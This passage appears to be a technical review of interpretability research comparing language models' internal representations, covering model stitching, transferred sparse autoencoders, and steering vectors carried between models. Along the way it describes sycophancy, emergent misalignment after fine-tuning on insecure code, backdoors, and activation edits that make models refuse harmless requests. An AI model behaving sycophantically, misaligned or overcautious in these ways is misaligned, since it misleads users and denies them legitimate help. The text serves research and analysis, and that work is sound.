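In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in 23 models from four families. For each model, a sparse classifier selected 42 to 101 feedforward units whose values predict sycophantic answers. They call these units behavioural anchor coordinates. They kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the units' variance, then compared the models on 6,678 examples. They ran this analysis on the units' activations and again on their contributions, meaning how far each unit's output points along the layer's total output. As a control, they repeated it with the same number of random units.

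| Average over pairs of models | Activations: selected units | Activations: random units | Contributions: selected units | Contributions: random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |
| Correlation when predicting one model's components from the other's | 0.473 | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.234 |

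The leading correlation is close to 1, but it is also high for random units. Chance alone can't explain the high correlation between random units, because independent noise with this many units and examples would give at most about 0.24. Random units in two models probably respond to the same general properties of the texts, such as topic or length. A high leading correlation is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation of sycophancy.

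Selected and random units differ more clearly in their mean correlation. However, the control has the same number of units but not necessarily the same number of components, so the two means may average over different numbers of correlations. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models share a leading component, while the remaining dimensions vary by model. For activations, the mean correlation was 0.627 within model families and 0.480 between them.

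Describing the selected units' activations took between 2 and 22 components, depending on the model. These components cover everything that makes the units vary, including the subject of the question, so the study doesn't establish how many dimensions sycophancy has.

### Telling one direction from several

The evidence for multi-dimensional representations is strongest for days and months, where interventions in two models support it. Years of the 20th century also form a circle in GPT-2, but Engels and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the circle. As examples of one-dimensional representations, they cite earlier studies of positions on an Othello board, latitude, longitude, and years of birth and death. Those studies show that one direction is enough to read the concept, but not that the model uses no other dimensions for it.

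Researchers usually find a concept's direction by taking the difference between two average activations, such as those for French and non-French text. This always gives a single direction, however many dimensions the concept has. To tell whether a concept takes up a subspace, researchers need to vary it over many values, or vary something else at the same time, as Bürger and colleagues did with negation.

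Engels and colleagues then measure how close the resulting points are to being reducible. For two-dimensional features, they try different rotations and record the lowest mutual information between the coordinates, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. They also look for the narrow band that contains the most points, since a band with many points suggests that one coordinate is often inactive. An irreducible feature has high mutual information at every rotation and no narrow band that contains many of the points.

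Unreliable steering can be an early sign that a behaviour needs more than one direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Widely scattered differences may mean that one direction is not enough, but they may also come from noisy examples. To tell which is true, a researcher can change the hidden state only within the proposed plane and check whether this controls the behaviour better than any single direction in it.

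## Can one model's hidden states stand in for another's?

Model stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's hidden states, whereas similarity scores and matched latents show only that the two models' states are related. A researcher cuts each network after a chosen layer and keeps the front of model A and the back of model B, with their weights frozen. They then run the same texts through both models and fit a simple map from A's hidden states to B's at the two cuts. To test the map, they run new text through the front of A, apply the map, and feed the result to the back of B.

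For language models, the usual measure is the added prediction loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If model B has a loss of 2.77 alone and 3.08 with model A's front half in place of its own, the stitch adds 0.31. This lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of e^0.31, or about 1.4.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 for image networks, and many of their hybrids came close to the accuracy of the originals. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it as a way to compare networks. They argued that the map must be simple, because a powerful enough map could learn to turn any representation into any other, and success then wouldn't be evidence about model A. As a check, they used an untrained network as the front of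 the hybrid, and it did badly, especially when the cut was late.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to fit the map, which it calls direct matching and task loss matching. Direct matching uses only the paired hidden states, usually with least squares. Task loss matching trains the map through B's later layers until the hybrid gives the right outputs. The experiments joined image networks that differed only in random seed. With task loss matching, the hybrids were nearly as accurate as the originals at most layers of one standard network, and even at the worst layer the hybrid kept 80% of B's accuracy. Direct matching often worked too, but failed badly at several layers.

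Stitching results and similarity scores don't always match. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, so under some conditions a high score guarantees a good stitch. The reverse doesn't hold, since Csiszárik and colleagues found stitched networks that performed well at quite different values of CKA.

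### Joining small and large language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They chose a layer in the smaller model and cut the larger one at the layer with the highest SVCCA. The cuts fall near the middle of the GPT-2 models and about three quarters of the way through the Gemma-2 models. For each pair they trained an affine map up, T↑, and an affine map down, T↓, by minimising

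‖T↑(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖T↓(h_B) − h_A‖² + ‖T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B‖²

over 180,000 samples of web text, with each term averaged over the entries of the vector. The first two terms are direct matching, and the last two push each map to undo the other. The table gives the prediction losses on new text.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back | Large model, mapped down and back up |
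|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Five of the six hybrids predict worse than either of the models they combine, so the map itself loses information. The sixth, with GPT-2 Small in front, predicts as well as GPT-2 Small alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the hybrid, but that describes only the sixth well. In the other five, some of the information may not be linearly related between the models. The fit may also contribute, because least squares weights errors equally in every direction, while some directions matter much more to the next layer than others.

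The team also mapped the small model's states into the larger model's space and back, which raised the loss by less than 1%. The test used no hidden states from the larger model, and the two maps were trained to cancel out, so this result is not evidence that the models agree.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder

With both maps, an SAE trained on the small model can run on the large one. T↓ maps the large model's hidden state into the small model's space, the SAE reconstructs it there, and T↑ maps the result back. Both maps are affine, so they fold into the SAE's weights. If M↓ and M↑ are the matrices of the two maps, the new encoder is W_enc M↓ and the new decoder is M↑ W_dec, with adjusted offsets.

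Used without changes, the moved SAEs left 39–52% of the larger model's variance unexplained, compared with 11–21% for the original SAEs in their own models. One reason for the gap is that a moved SAE can read and write only within a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model has. For the Pythia pair, that is 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions.

The moved weights are more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of a full SAE run. It excludes training the small model's SAE, which takes about two thirds as much computation as a full run on the larger model and therefore more than the method saves. The method is useful for someone who already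 has the small model's SAE or wants SAEs for both models.

The latents also moved less during training than randomly initialised ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps had placed them near their final directions. But an SAE's dictionary depends partly on its random seed, so a latent may stay near its starting point only because it started there, even if the larger model does not favour that direction over others nearby.

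### Which features and languages survive

To see what kinds of feature transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences five times, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. They called a latent structural if it was active in every version (for example, one that detects the last comma in a list) and semantic otherwise. For each latent, they multiplied its activation by its direct effect on the correct next token, then correlated this product between the original model and the larger one. In GPT-2, structural latents mostly transferred fairly well, while many semantic latents were at the top of the range and many at the bottom. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. However, the labels are noisy, and a correlation doesn't show that the larger model uses the latent.

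Mapping Pythia-160M's hidden states into Pythia-70M's space let a probe trained on the smaller model work on the larger one. Averaged over eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes built from a few SAE latents also transferred better than chance without retraining on most datasets, but not on those about code and language.

The team computed a steering direction for each of 20 European languages from the difference between average hidden states on that language and on English. They transferred each direction between the two Gemma-2 models and counted how many of 163 English prompts got a reply in the target language. Without steering, at most 1% of the prompts did. The table shows eight of the languages.

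| Replies in the target language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

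In the 2B model, recovery was above 80% for six languages (German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) and 15% or less for nine others. Chen and colleagues describe this as a distribution with two peaks, one near complete transfer and one near none.

The results in the 9B model are harder to interpret. Native steering towards French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese reached only 7–9%, while the carried vectors reached 53–69%, so the native vectors, or the strength at which the team applied them, must have been poor. Because the team caps recovery at 100%, these four languages count as complete transfers. Latvian counts as a failed transfer, although there was no native effect to recover. Some of the two-peaked shape in this transfer direction therefore comes from poor native steering.

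Transfer was better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the maps. Latvian is rare in that text, so the map may have caused the failure, which therefore doesn't show that the models lack a shared direction for Latvian.

### Reading one model through another's output head

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) joined two models as late as possible. They ran all of one model's layers, mapped its final hidden state into the second model's space, and used only the second model's output head (the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each token) to choose the next token. Some of these hybrids produced coherent text. Language-model judges gave the better pairs 60–70% of a single model's score.

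On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, hybrids that passed one model's hidden states to another model's output head scored about as well as the model that supplied the hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and 68% with the head of Gemma3-270M, a much smaller model that scored 22% alone. The reverse hybrid, with Gemma's hidden states and Qwen's head, scored 21%. We would expect this because the receiving model contributes only a single matrix, so the hybrid is close to being the whole first model with its outputs relabelled.

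The relabelling explains why tokenizers mattered so much. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched exactly correlated with the quality of the text at 0.90. Pairs that produced good text matched on at least 67% of tokens, while pairs that failed matched on at most 24%.

Gorbett and Jana also tried cutting Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at earlier layers. Accuracy was 0% at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth, and rose only at the last one or two layers. They conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output space and not evidence of shared reasoning. This seems to contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, whose stitches near the middle of GPT-2 models increased the loss by only about 0.3.

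The two experiments probably test different things. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding the mapped state with the target's output head and don't mention running the target's remaining layers first. If the hybrid skipped those layers, it would fail even with a perfect map, because a model's own mid-layer states need further processing before its output head can decode them. They also report that the maps for the middle layers fit the training pairs to machine precision. With 1.55 million pairs and about 4,000 dimensions, the reported error can hardly be the distance between mapped and real states. It is more likely the solver's numerical error. The sweep is therefore weak evidence against agreement in the middle layers.

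### How narrow can the map be?

If a low-rank map (one whose outputs span only a few dimensions) were enough for a good stitch, the models would need to share only a small subspace. The last column of the table of losses gives indirect evidence, because there the larger model's hidden state passes through the smaller model's width. Reducing GPT-2 Medium from 1,024 to 768 dimensions added 0.04 to its loss, Pythia-160M from 768 to 512 added 0.15, and Gemma-2 9B from 3,584 to 2,304 added 0.30. The maps also had to match the smaller model's states, so a bottleneck trained only to preserve the larger model's predictions would probably add less loss.

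Far fewer dimensions can be enough at the output. Gemma3-270M's hidden states have only 640 dimensions, so Qwen's 3,584-dimensional states passed through at most 640, yet nearly all of the accuracy on MMLU remained. But MMLU questions only require choosing among four letters, which takes very little of the information in a hidden state.

Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately lowered the rank of the map between image networks. They found that a principal component's variance is a poor guide to how much it matters to the receiving network. A low-rank map that keeps only the highest-variance directions can therefore discard important ones. CKA and SVCCA have the same weakness.

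### Does one layer correspond to one layer?

All these stitches pair a single layer of model A with a single layer of model B. If B does in one layer what A does over three, no single layer of A matches that layer of B, and the comparison understates how similar the models are.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) presents MATCHA, a method that lets each target layer draw on every source layer. It averages the source model's layers, using positive weights that depend on the target layer and the text, then passes the result through a projection and a small nonlinear network that all layers share. The team trained it on final-token states from about 1,000 prompts, for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

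The learned weights roughly follow depth, with each target layer drawing on a band of neighbouring source layers. To test the maps, the team checked how often a mapped state's nearest neighbour among the target's real states came from the same prompt. It did so 81–85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 69–76% when the same method used only one source layer, at the same relative depth as the target layer.

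The gain from mixing layers seems to come more from adapting the weights to each text, which makes the map more flexible, than from using several layers. When the weights were the same for every text, the share was about 71%, no better than with one layer. This weakens the case that one-to-one matching misses a good deal of agreement. Keeping only the strongest source layer after training hurt performance badly, but the rest of the map had been trained on the full mixture.

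The effect on predictions was also small. Sudakov and colleagues compared sets of the five most likely next tokens, and the overlap rose by at most 0.014 over the best one-to-one map, from 0.41–0.45. A hallucination probe carried between models improved by up to about 0.04 in AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Steering vectors against refusal improved more when carried between models. One-to-one matching loses something, but probably not enough to change how similar the models appear.

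### Stitching networks that use different information

A successful stitch shows that the later layers of B can use the information in A's mapped hidden states. It doesn't show that the two models divide this information into the same directions. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the stitch would be perfect even though B has no feature for French. A successful stitch also doesn't show that A's hidden states contain all the information in B's, because, as *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out, the map can ignore variation that occurs naturally in B's hidden states.

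Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that a stitch may not even show that the networks hold similar information. They trained one image network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise greyscale digits. They then assigned each colour to a digit and used the colour patches to train a stitch from the first network into the second. The hybrid was 100% accurate, although its inputs contained no digits. Random vectors, scattered around one centre per class, could also replace the front network. When they fed such vectors into a network trained on ImageNet at the third block or later, accuracy was 97–100%.

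Smith and colleagues think this works because the hidden states form well-separated clusters, and the stitch only has to send each cluster to the right place. With ten classes and hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can send the ten cluster centres almost anywhere. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the hidden states may not be linearly related or the training may have missed a good map.

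Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one small image network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the map between the networks was finding hidden states that led to similar answers, rather than reproducing those the receiving network normally produces at that layer.

One reply is to fit the map by direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity (2024) favour in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* because a map fitted without the correct answers can't be tuned to produce them. Chen and colleagues and Gorbett and Jana both fitted their maps this way. Their hybrids also predicted running text from tens of thousands of possible tokens, which makes the trick with clusters much harder than it is with ten image classes.

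Direct matching does not fully solve the problem, though. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a front network on pictures in which coloured pixels indicated the class, so the network could ignore the objects. Even with direct matching, they could still stitch this network into the late layers of an ordinary classifier.

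They address this by fitting the map on inputs that reveal what the front network ignores. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network represents it almost exactly as it represents the picture. They then fit the map so that the hybrid responds to this altered input as the receiving network does by itself. If the front network uses only the pixels, the altered input need not contain a recognisable cat, and the map can learn nothing useful from the receiving network's response to it. On ordinary test pictures, agreement between the two networks then fell to chance, while networks that differed only in seed still agreed much better.

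Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists to check their method against. Applying the method to language models would require finding different texts that one model represents almost identically, which is harder than adjusting pixels because tokens can't be changed by small amounts.

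## Do steering vectors still work when carried to another model?

Model stitching passes a whole hidden state from one model to another. To test whether two models share a particular direction, researchers can take only that direction from the first model, add it to the second model's hidden states, and see whether it has the same effect.

### Carrying a vector step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to carry a refusal vector from model A to model B. They run A on harmful and harmless requests, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, δ, is A's steering vector. They then use a shared set of texts to fit a linear map M from A's hidden states to B's, and the carried vector is Mδ. Because δ is a difference, any constant offset in the map cancels out. They add the carried vector to B's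 hidden states while B answers harmless requests, and count how often it refuses.

The researcher compares this count with the effects of B's native vector and of random directions of the same length. The random control matters because a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. A stricter control is a random direction from A, carried through the same map.

### The results of 2025

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that an affine map relates the hidden states of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They reasoned that each model's hidden states are a projection of one universal feature space, with the same features active at the same strength in both models. Even if that is true, the map from model A to model B is exact only if A's projection keeps everything that B's keeps, which is unlikely when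 A is the smaller model.

One study fitted a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens of general text and used it to carry over steering vectors for 13 traits, such as narcissism. It measured how strongly the larger model preferred one of two answers to each question. Preferences under the carried vectors and under the larger model's own vectors had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the trait. But these correlations compare preferences after steering, not the changes that steering caused. The model's preferences vary between questions even without steering, so a carried vector with no effect could still produce a high correlation.

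Bello and colleagues also fitted a linear map from 16,384 SAE directions in the larger model to 16,384 in the smaller one, and took its low error, about 114, as support. If the directions have length one, as is usual for SAEs, unrelated directions would give about the same error. The square root of their summed squares would be 128, and a least-squares fit from 3,584 dimensions would remove about 22% of the squared length by chance, leaving an error of 113. The random matrices used for comparison had larger errors, probably because their entries were larger.

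*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. It used their output embeddings, the vectors that a model compares with its final hidden state to score each possible next token, and found the best least-squares map between the two models' embeddings of 100,000 tokens. Adding a token's output embedding to the final hidden state makes that token more likely. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector added at an earlier layer can also affect the final state. The map should therefore preserve which words a vector promotes. Across seven behaviours, vectors carried from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version mostly had effects similar to those of the 8B version's own vectors. Vectors meant to reduce toxic language also mostly worked when carried between four sizes of GPT-2.

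*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) carried vectors for 11 concepts between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which have different tokenizers or training data. It reports that carried vectors outperformed native ones in 31 of 42 cases for seven of the concepts. Comparing each carried vector in the results separately with the native one gives 38 of 84, or about half. Either way, the carried vectors worked about as well as the native ones. Random maps left the models' answers near 50%, the rate of guessing between two options.

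However, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, a least-squares map can reproduce B's hidden states on those texts exactly. It then maps A's difference of means to B's, so the carried vector is identical to B's native vector, regardless of what the two models have in common. Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the map on texts for another concept. The table averages their results for two emotions over the six ordered pairs of models. A language model scored how strongly each output expressed the emotion, from 0 to 10.

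| Concept | No steering | Native vector | Carried, map from the concept's own texts | Carried, map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

When the map is fitted on other texts, recovery falls to about 42% for happiness and 15% for fear. It falls much less for the seven other concepts, on multiple-choice questions. The texts for all seven use the same question format, so those for one concept may have been similar enough to those for another for the map to still work.

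*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), by Oozeer and colleagues, reports that vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off) transferred successfully between models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Bello and colleagues, the study mainly used a nonlinear map, trained it on the data that defined the vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. The objection to Huang and colleagues' main result therefore applies here too. Fitting the map on general text doesn't guarantee success either, since Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on web text and many of their language vectors still failed when carried to another model.

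### Two conflicting results from 2026

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) added the controls that earlier studies lacked. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was fine-tuned on. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then counted how many of 115 unrelated prompts got a response containing code. To suppress the behaviour, Syed subtracted a steering vector equal to the average hidden state after fine-tuning minus the average before it.

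Native vectors reduced the count by 21 to 51 prompts. In three of the four models, random vectors of the same length changed it by at most two prompts. Carried vectors reduced the count by 13 to 46 prompts in six of the 12 ordered pairs. But in all six, at least one control vector of the same length had at least half the carried vector's effect. Syed concludes that the carried vectors influence behaviour, but the effect doesn't depend on their specific direction.

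Random vectors had almost no effect at the length of the native vectors, but a large effect at the length of the carried ones. The carried vectors were therefore probably much longer, long enough that a vector in almost any direction would disrupt the model. A disrupted model may well write less code, so the count could fall without the misalignment being corrected. Syed's result shows that these carried vectors failed, but a test at the native vectors' length would be better evidence of whether the models share the direction.

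A 2026 study by Agarwal was more positive. According to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues' *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), the study found that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) notes that Agarwal summarised the effect of steering by a win rate at a chosen strength, so the results might differ at other strengths.

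### A test on 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test so far, fitting ridge regression maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models. The models came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They scaled every hidden state to length one before fitting and added native, carried and random directions at the same strength, so differences in length cannot explain the results.

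Each model's refusal direction was built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested on 64 other harmless requests. Each target model was steered at the lowest of five strengths at which its own direction made it refuse at least half of those 64 requests. Mistral-7B was excluded as a target because it rarely refuses even harmful requests, which left 100 pairs of source and target models.

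They also carried over two tools that read the hidden state without changing it. The first is a correctness direction, which scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They built it from 50 questions with known answers by averaging the difference between the hidden state for the correct answer and the mean hidden state for the wrong ones. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The second is a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews.

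The main variable was the text used to fit the map. One map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Another was fitted on those questions plus task prompts, which are unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on. For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, different from those used to build or test the direction. The table shows recovery, except in the last column, which gives the carried probe's accuracy minus the native probe's.

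| Map fitted on | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 points |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 points |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | −1.4 points |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 points |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 points |
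| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | −42.0 points |

ARC has large negative values because Armstrong and colleagues measure recovery relative to the accuracy a model reaches without the tool. Answers chosen with a random direction are roughly guesses, so their accuracy is much lower.

Llama-3.1-70B's replies illustrate the refusal figures. With a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B added, the model was asked for three jobs related to computer programming. It answered normally if the map between the two models was built from ordinary questions, but if the map was built using task prompts, it replied that it couldn't help, as it did when its own refusal direction was added.

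Recovery averaged 54% but varied by target, from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. Model family mattered little, with recovery of 58% within families and 53% between them. When the map included task prompts, model size also mattered little. Vectors from the 1B Llama model steered the 70B one with 101% recovery, and the two smallest targets reached 97% and 102%. This doesn't fit Agarwal's finding that transfer gets worse in small models, though different maps and concepts could explain why.

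Recovery is a ratio at a single strength, and such ratios can be misleading, so a value above 100% doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. When Pinto compared steering in chat and in agents, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others in all five cases tested. Armstrong and colleagues also compared effects over the full range of strengths, for one set of random draws, and found recovery of 95% with task prompts and 67% with ordinary questions. By the same measure, the target's own direction reached 96% when they computed it, like the carried directions, from hidden states scaled to length one, so transfer with task prompts was nearly complete.

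### Why the map's training text matters

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to coverage, which is how much the texts used to fit the map vary along the direction being transferred. A map can't learn how to transfer a direction if its training texts never vary along it.

To make this precise, suppose that B's hidden states are a linear function of A's, plus a constant and random noise: h_B = L h_A + b + noise. Let sᵢ be the sum of squares of A's centred training states along their i-th principal component, and let λ be the penalty in ridge regression. On average over the noise, the fitted map multiplies each component of a vector by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) and then applies L. The factor is close to 1 where the texts vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all. If S stands for this shrinking step, the coverage score of a steering vector δ is

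c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖.

The native vector is Lδ and the carried one is LSδ, so they differ by L applied to the missing part, δ − Sδ. If δ has components aᵢ, the missing part has components aᵢλ/(sᵢ + λ). Because sᵢ² + λ² is at most (sᵢ + λ)², the squared lengths of Sδ and the missing part sum to at most ‖δ‖². The missing part therefore has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²).

Applying L stretches the missing part by at most ‖L‖, the largest factor by which L stretches any vector. The sine of the angle θ between the native and carried vectors is at most the length of their difference divided by the length of the native vector. This gives

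sin θ ≤ k√(1 − c²), where k = ‖L‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖Lδ‖.

k is at least 1, and it equals 1 if L stretches no vector more than δ. For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with task prompts. With k = 1, the angle can therefore be at most about 28 degrees for ordinary questions and 6 degrees for task prompts. With k = 3, the limit for task prompts rises to about 17 degrees, and there is no limit for ordinary questions because the right-hand side is greater than 1.

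The coverage score can be computed without labels from the target, and it tracks recovery well across maps. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But among pairs of models that all used the ordinary-question map, coverage had almost no correlation with refusal recovery (−0.05), so it can't be used to pick the best source model. Scores also can't be compared between tools. With that map, TruthfulQA had a coverage of 0.64 and a recovery of 77%, while refusal had higher coverage and lower recovery.

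A vector that is off by 28 degrees still has 88% of its length along the native direction, so that error alone wouldn't explain why refusal recovered only 54%. Steering more strongly didn't make up the difference either. At the best strength for each, the carried direction made targets refuse 62% of harmless requests on average, compared with 88% for the native one. Either k is well above 1 for many pairs, or the linear relation that holds for ordinary questions changes somewhat for harmful requests.

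The ARC result shows that a map's training data must cover the kind of hidden states a tool uses, as well as the topic of the text. The map was trained on ordinary questions, including 600 from ARC, but it recovered only 16% of the native gain on ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and the map's training data contained only questions.

Coverage may also explain why maps fail across domains, as *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) had reported earlier. In the later study, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. R² is the share of variance a map explains, and a negative value means its predictions are worse than always guessing the domain's average. A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well (0.47) as the nine separate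 maps did on their own domains, but one fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth.

The map could still carry directions well despite these negative values. A steering vector depends only on how prompts differ from one another, and a map can predict those differences correctly while getting a new domain's average wrong. But in the more direct test, on refusal, the map fitted only on mathematics problems recovered 2%.

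Poor coverage could explain part of Syed's result too. Syed fitted the maps on hidden states from before the fine-tuning, so none came from a misaligned model. The states apparently came from the same 115 prompts, so they would vary along at most 114 directions in spaces with more than a thousand dimensions. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test misalignment vectors, so it remains unknown whether a map with better coverage would carry them.

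### Is 102% stronger evidence than 54%?

A recovery of 102% is weaker evidence for a shared refusal direction than one of 54%, because the map behind it was fitted on both harmful and harmless requests. If such a map fits those prompts well, it must take A's average harmful state close to B's, and likewise for the harmless ones. It therefore takes A's difference of means close to B's, which is B's native direction except that the prompts differ. This requires no labels, because the fitting pairs the two models' states on the same prompt.

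This would work for almost any two models that separate harmful from harmless requests, even if nothing else about their hidden states corresponded. It is a milder form of choosing a map that makes two directions line up. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions also gave a recovery of 102%, as we would expect if the map mainly had to learn two averages. To test this, we could shuffle the pairs within each group before fitting the map, so that each harmful request in A is paired with a random harmful request in B, and likewise for the harmless ones. If recovery stayed near 102%, the averages alone would explain it.

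The 54% is better evidence because the refusal direction's place in B was inferred from how the two models represent ordinary questions. Random directions carried through the same map had no effect, so the result depends on which direction is carried. It shows that what triggers refusal in A is linearly related to something that triggers refusal in B. Like any result from a carried direction, it doesn't show that B represents refusal as a single feature.

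Armstrong and colleagues concede part of this. They also built the refusal direction directly in the target model from the same 16 prompts per group, and its recovery was 97%, compared with 103% for the carried direction in the same runs. Building the direction requires only prompts sorted into harmful and harmless, so carrying it saves no labelling. They still take its transfer as evidence that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. But if the map could learn the direction from the task prompts, only the result from ordinary questions supports that conclusion.

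Part of the objection doesn't apply to the correctness and sentiment tools. The table compares carrying each tool over to the target model with building it there from the same prompts. The values are recovery, except for sentiment, where they are the difference from the native probe's accuracy.

| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
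| Refusal, 16 per group | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −22.3 points | −12.7 points |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

To find a direction without labels, Armstrong and colleagues took the one along which the target model's hidden states varied most. This worked well for refusal, because the prompts fall into two obvious groups. It failed for ARC and sentiment, where the texts differ more in other ways. The carried directions therefore supplied information that this method couldn't find in the target. On ARC, the carried direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions.

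The success of these tools is also harder to explain by the averages of two groups. Armstrong and colleagues fitted the map on every possible answer to each question, without marking the correct one, and then tested the tool on other questions. For the tool to work, the map had to preserve a fairly small difference between similar texts and apply it to new ones. But the fitting data still included the target's hidden states for both correct and wrong answers, so the map may have learned part of this difference from the task prompts rather than from a general correspondence between the models. Armstrong and colleagues also never used these tools to steer, so their results show that a carried direction can be used to detect correctness and sentiment in another model, but not that it can change them.

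## Do models agree up to a rotation, or only up to a general linear map?

Most teams that transferred steering vectors between models used general linear maps, which can rotate, stretch, and shear a space. If a rotation works just as well, the models share both a subspace and the angles between concepts, so concepts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Researchers can then use the same matrix to transfer probes and steering vectors.

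### What next-token training leaves open

A language model has an output vector u_y for each token y, and scores the token by the dot product of u_y with the final hidden state h. It turns the scores into probabilities with

p(y) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ_z exp(h·u_z).

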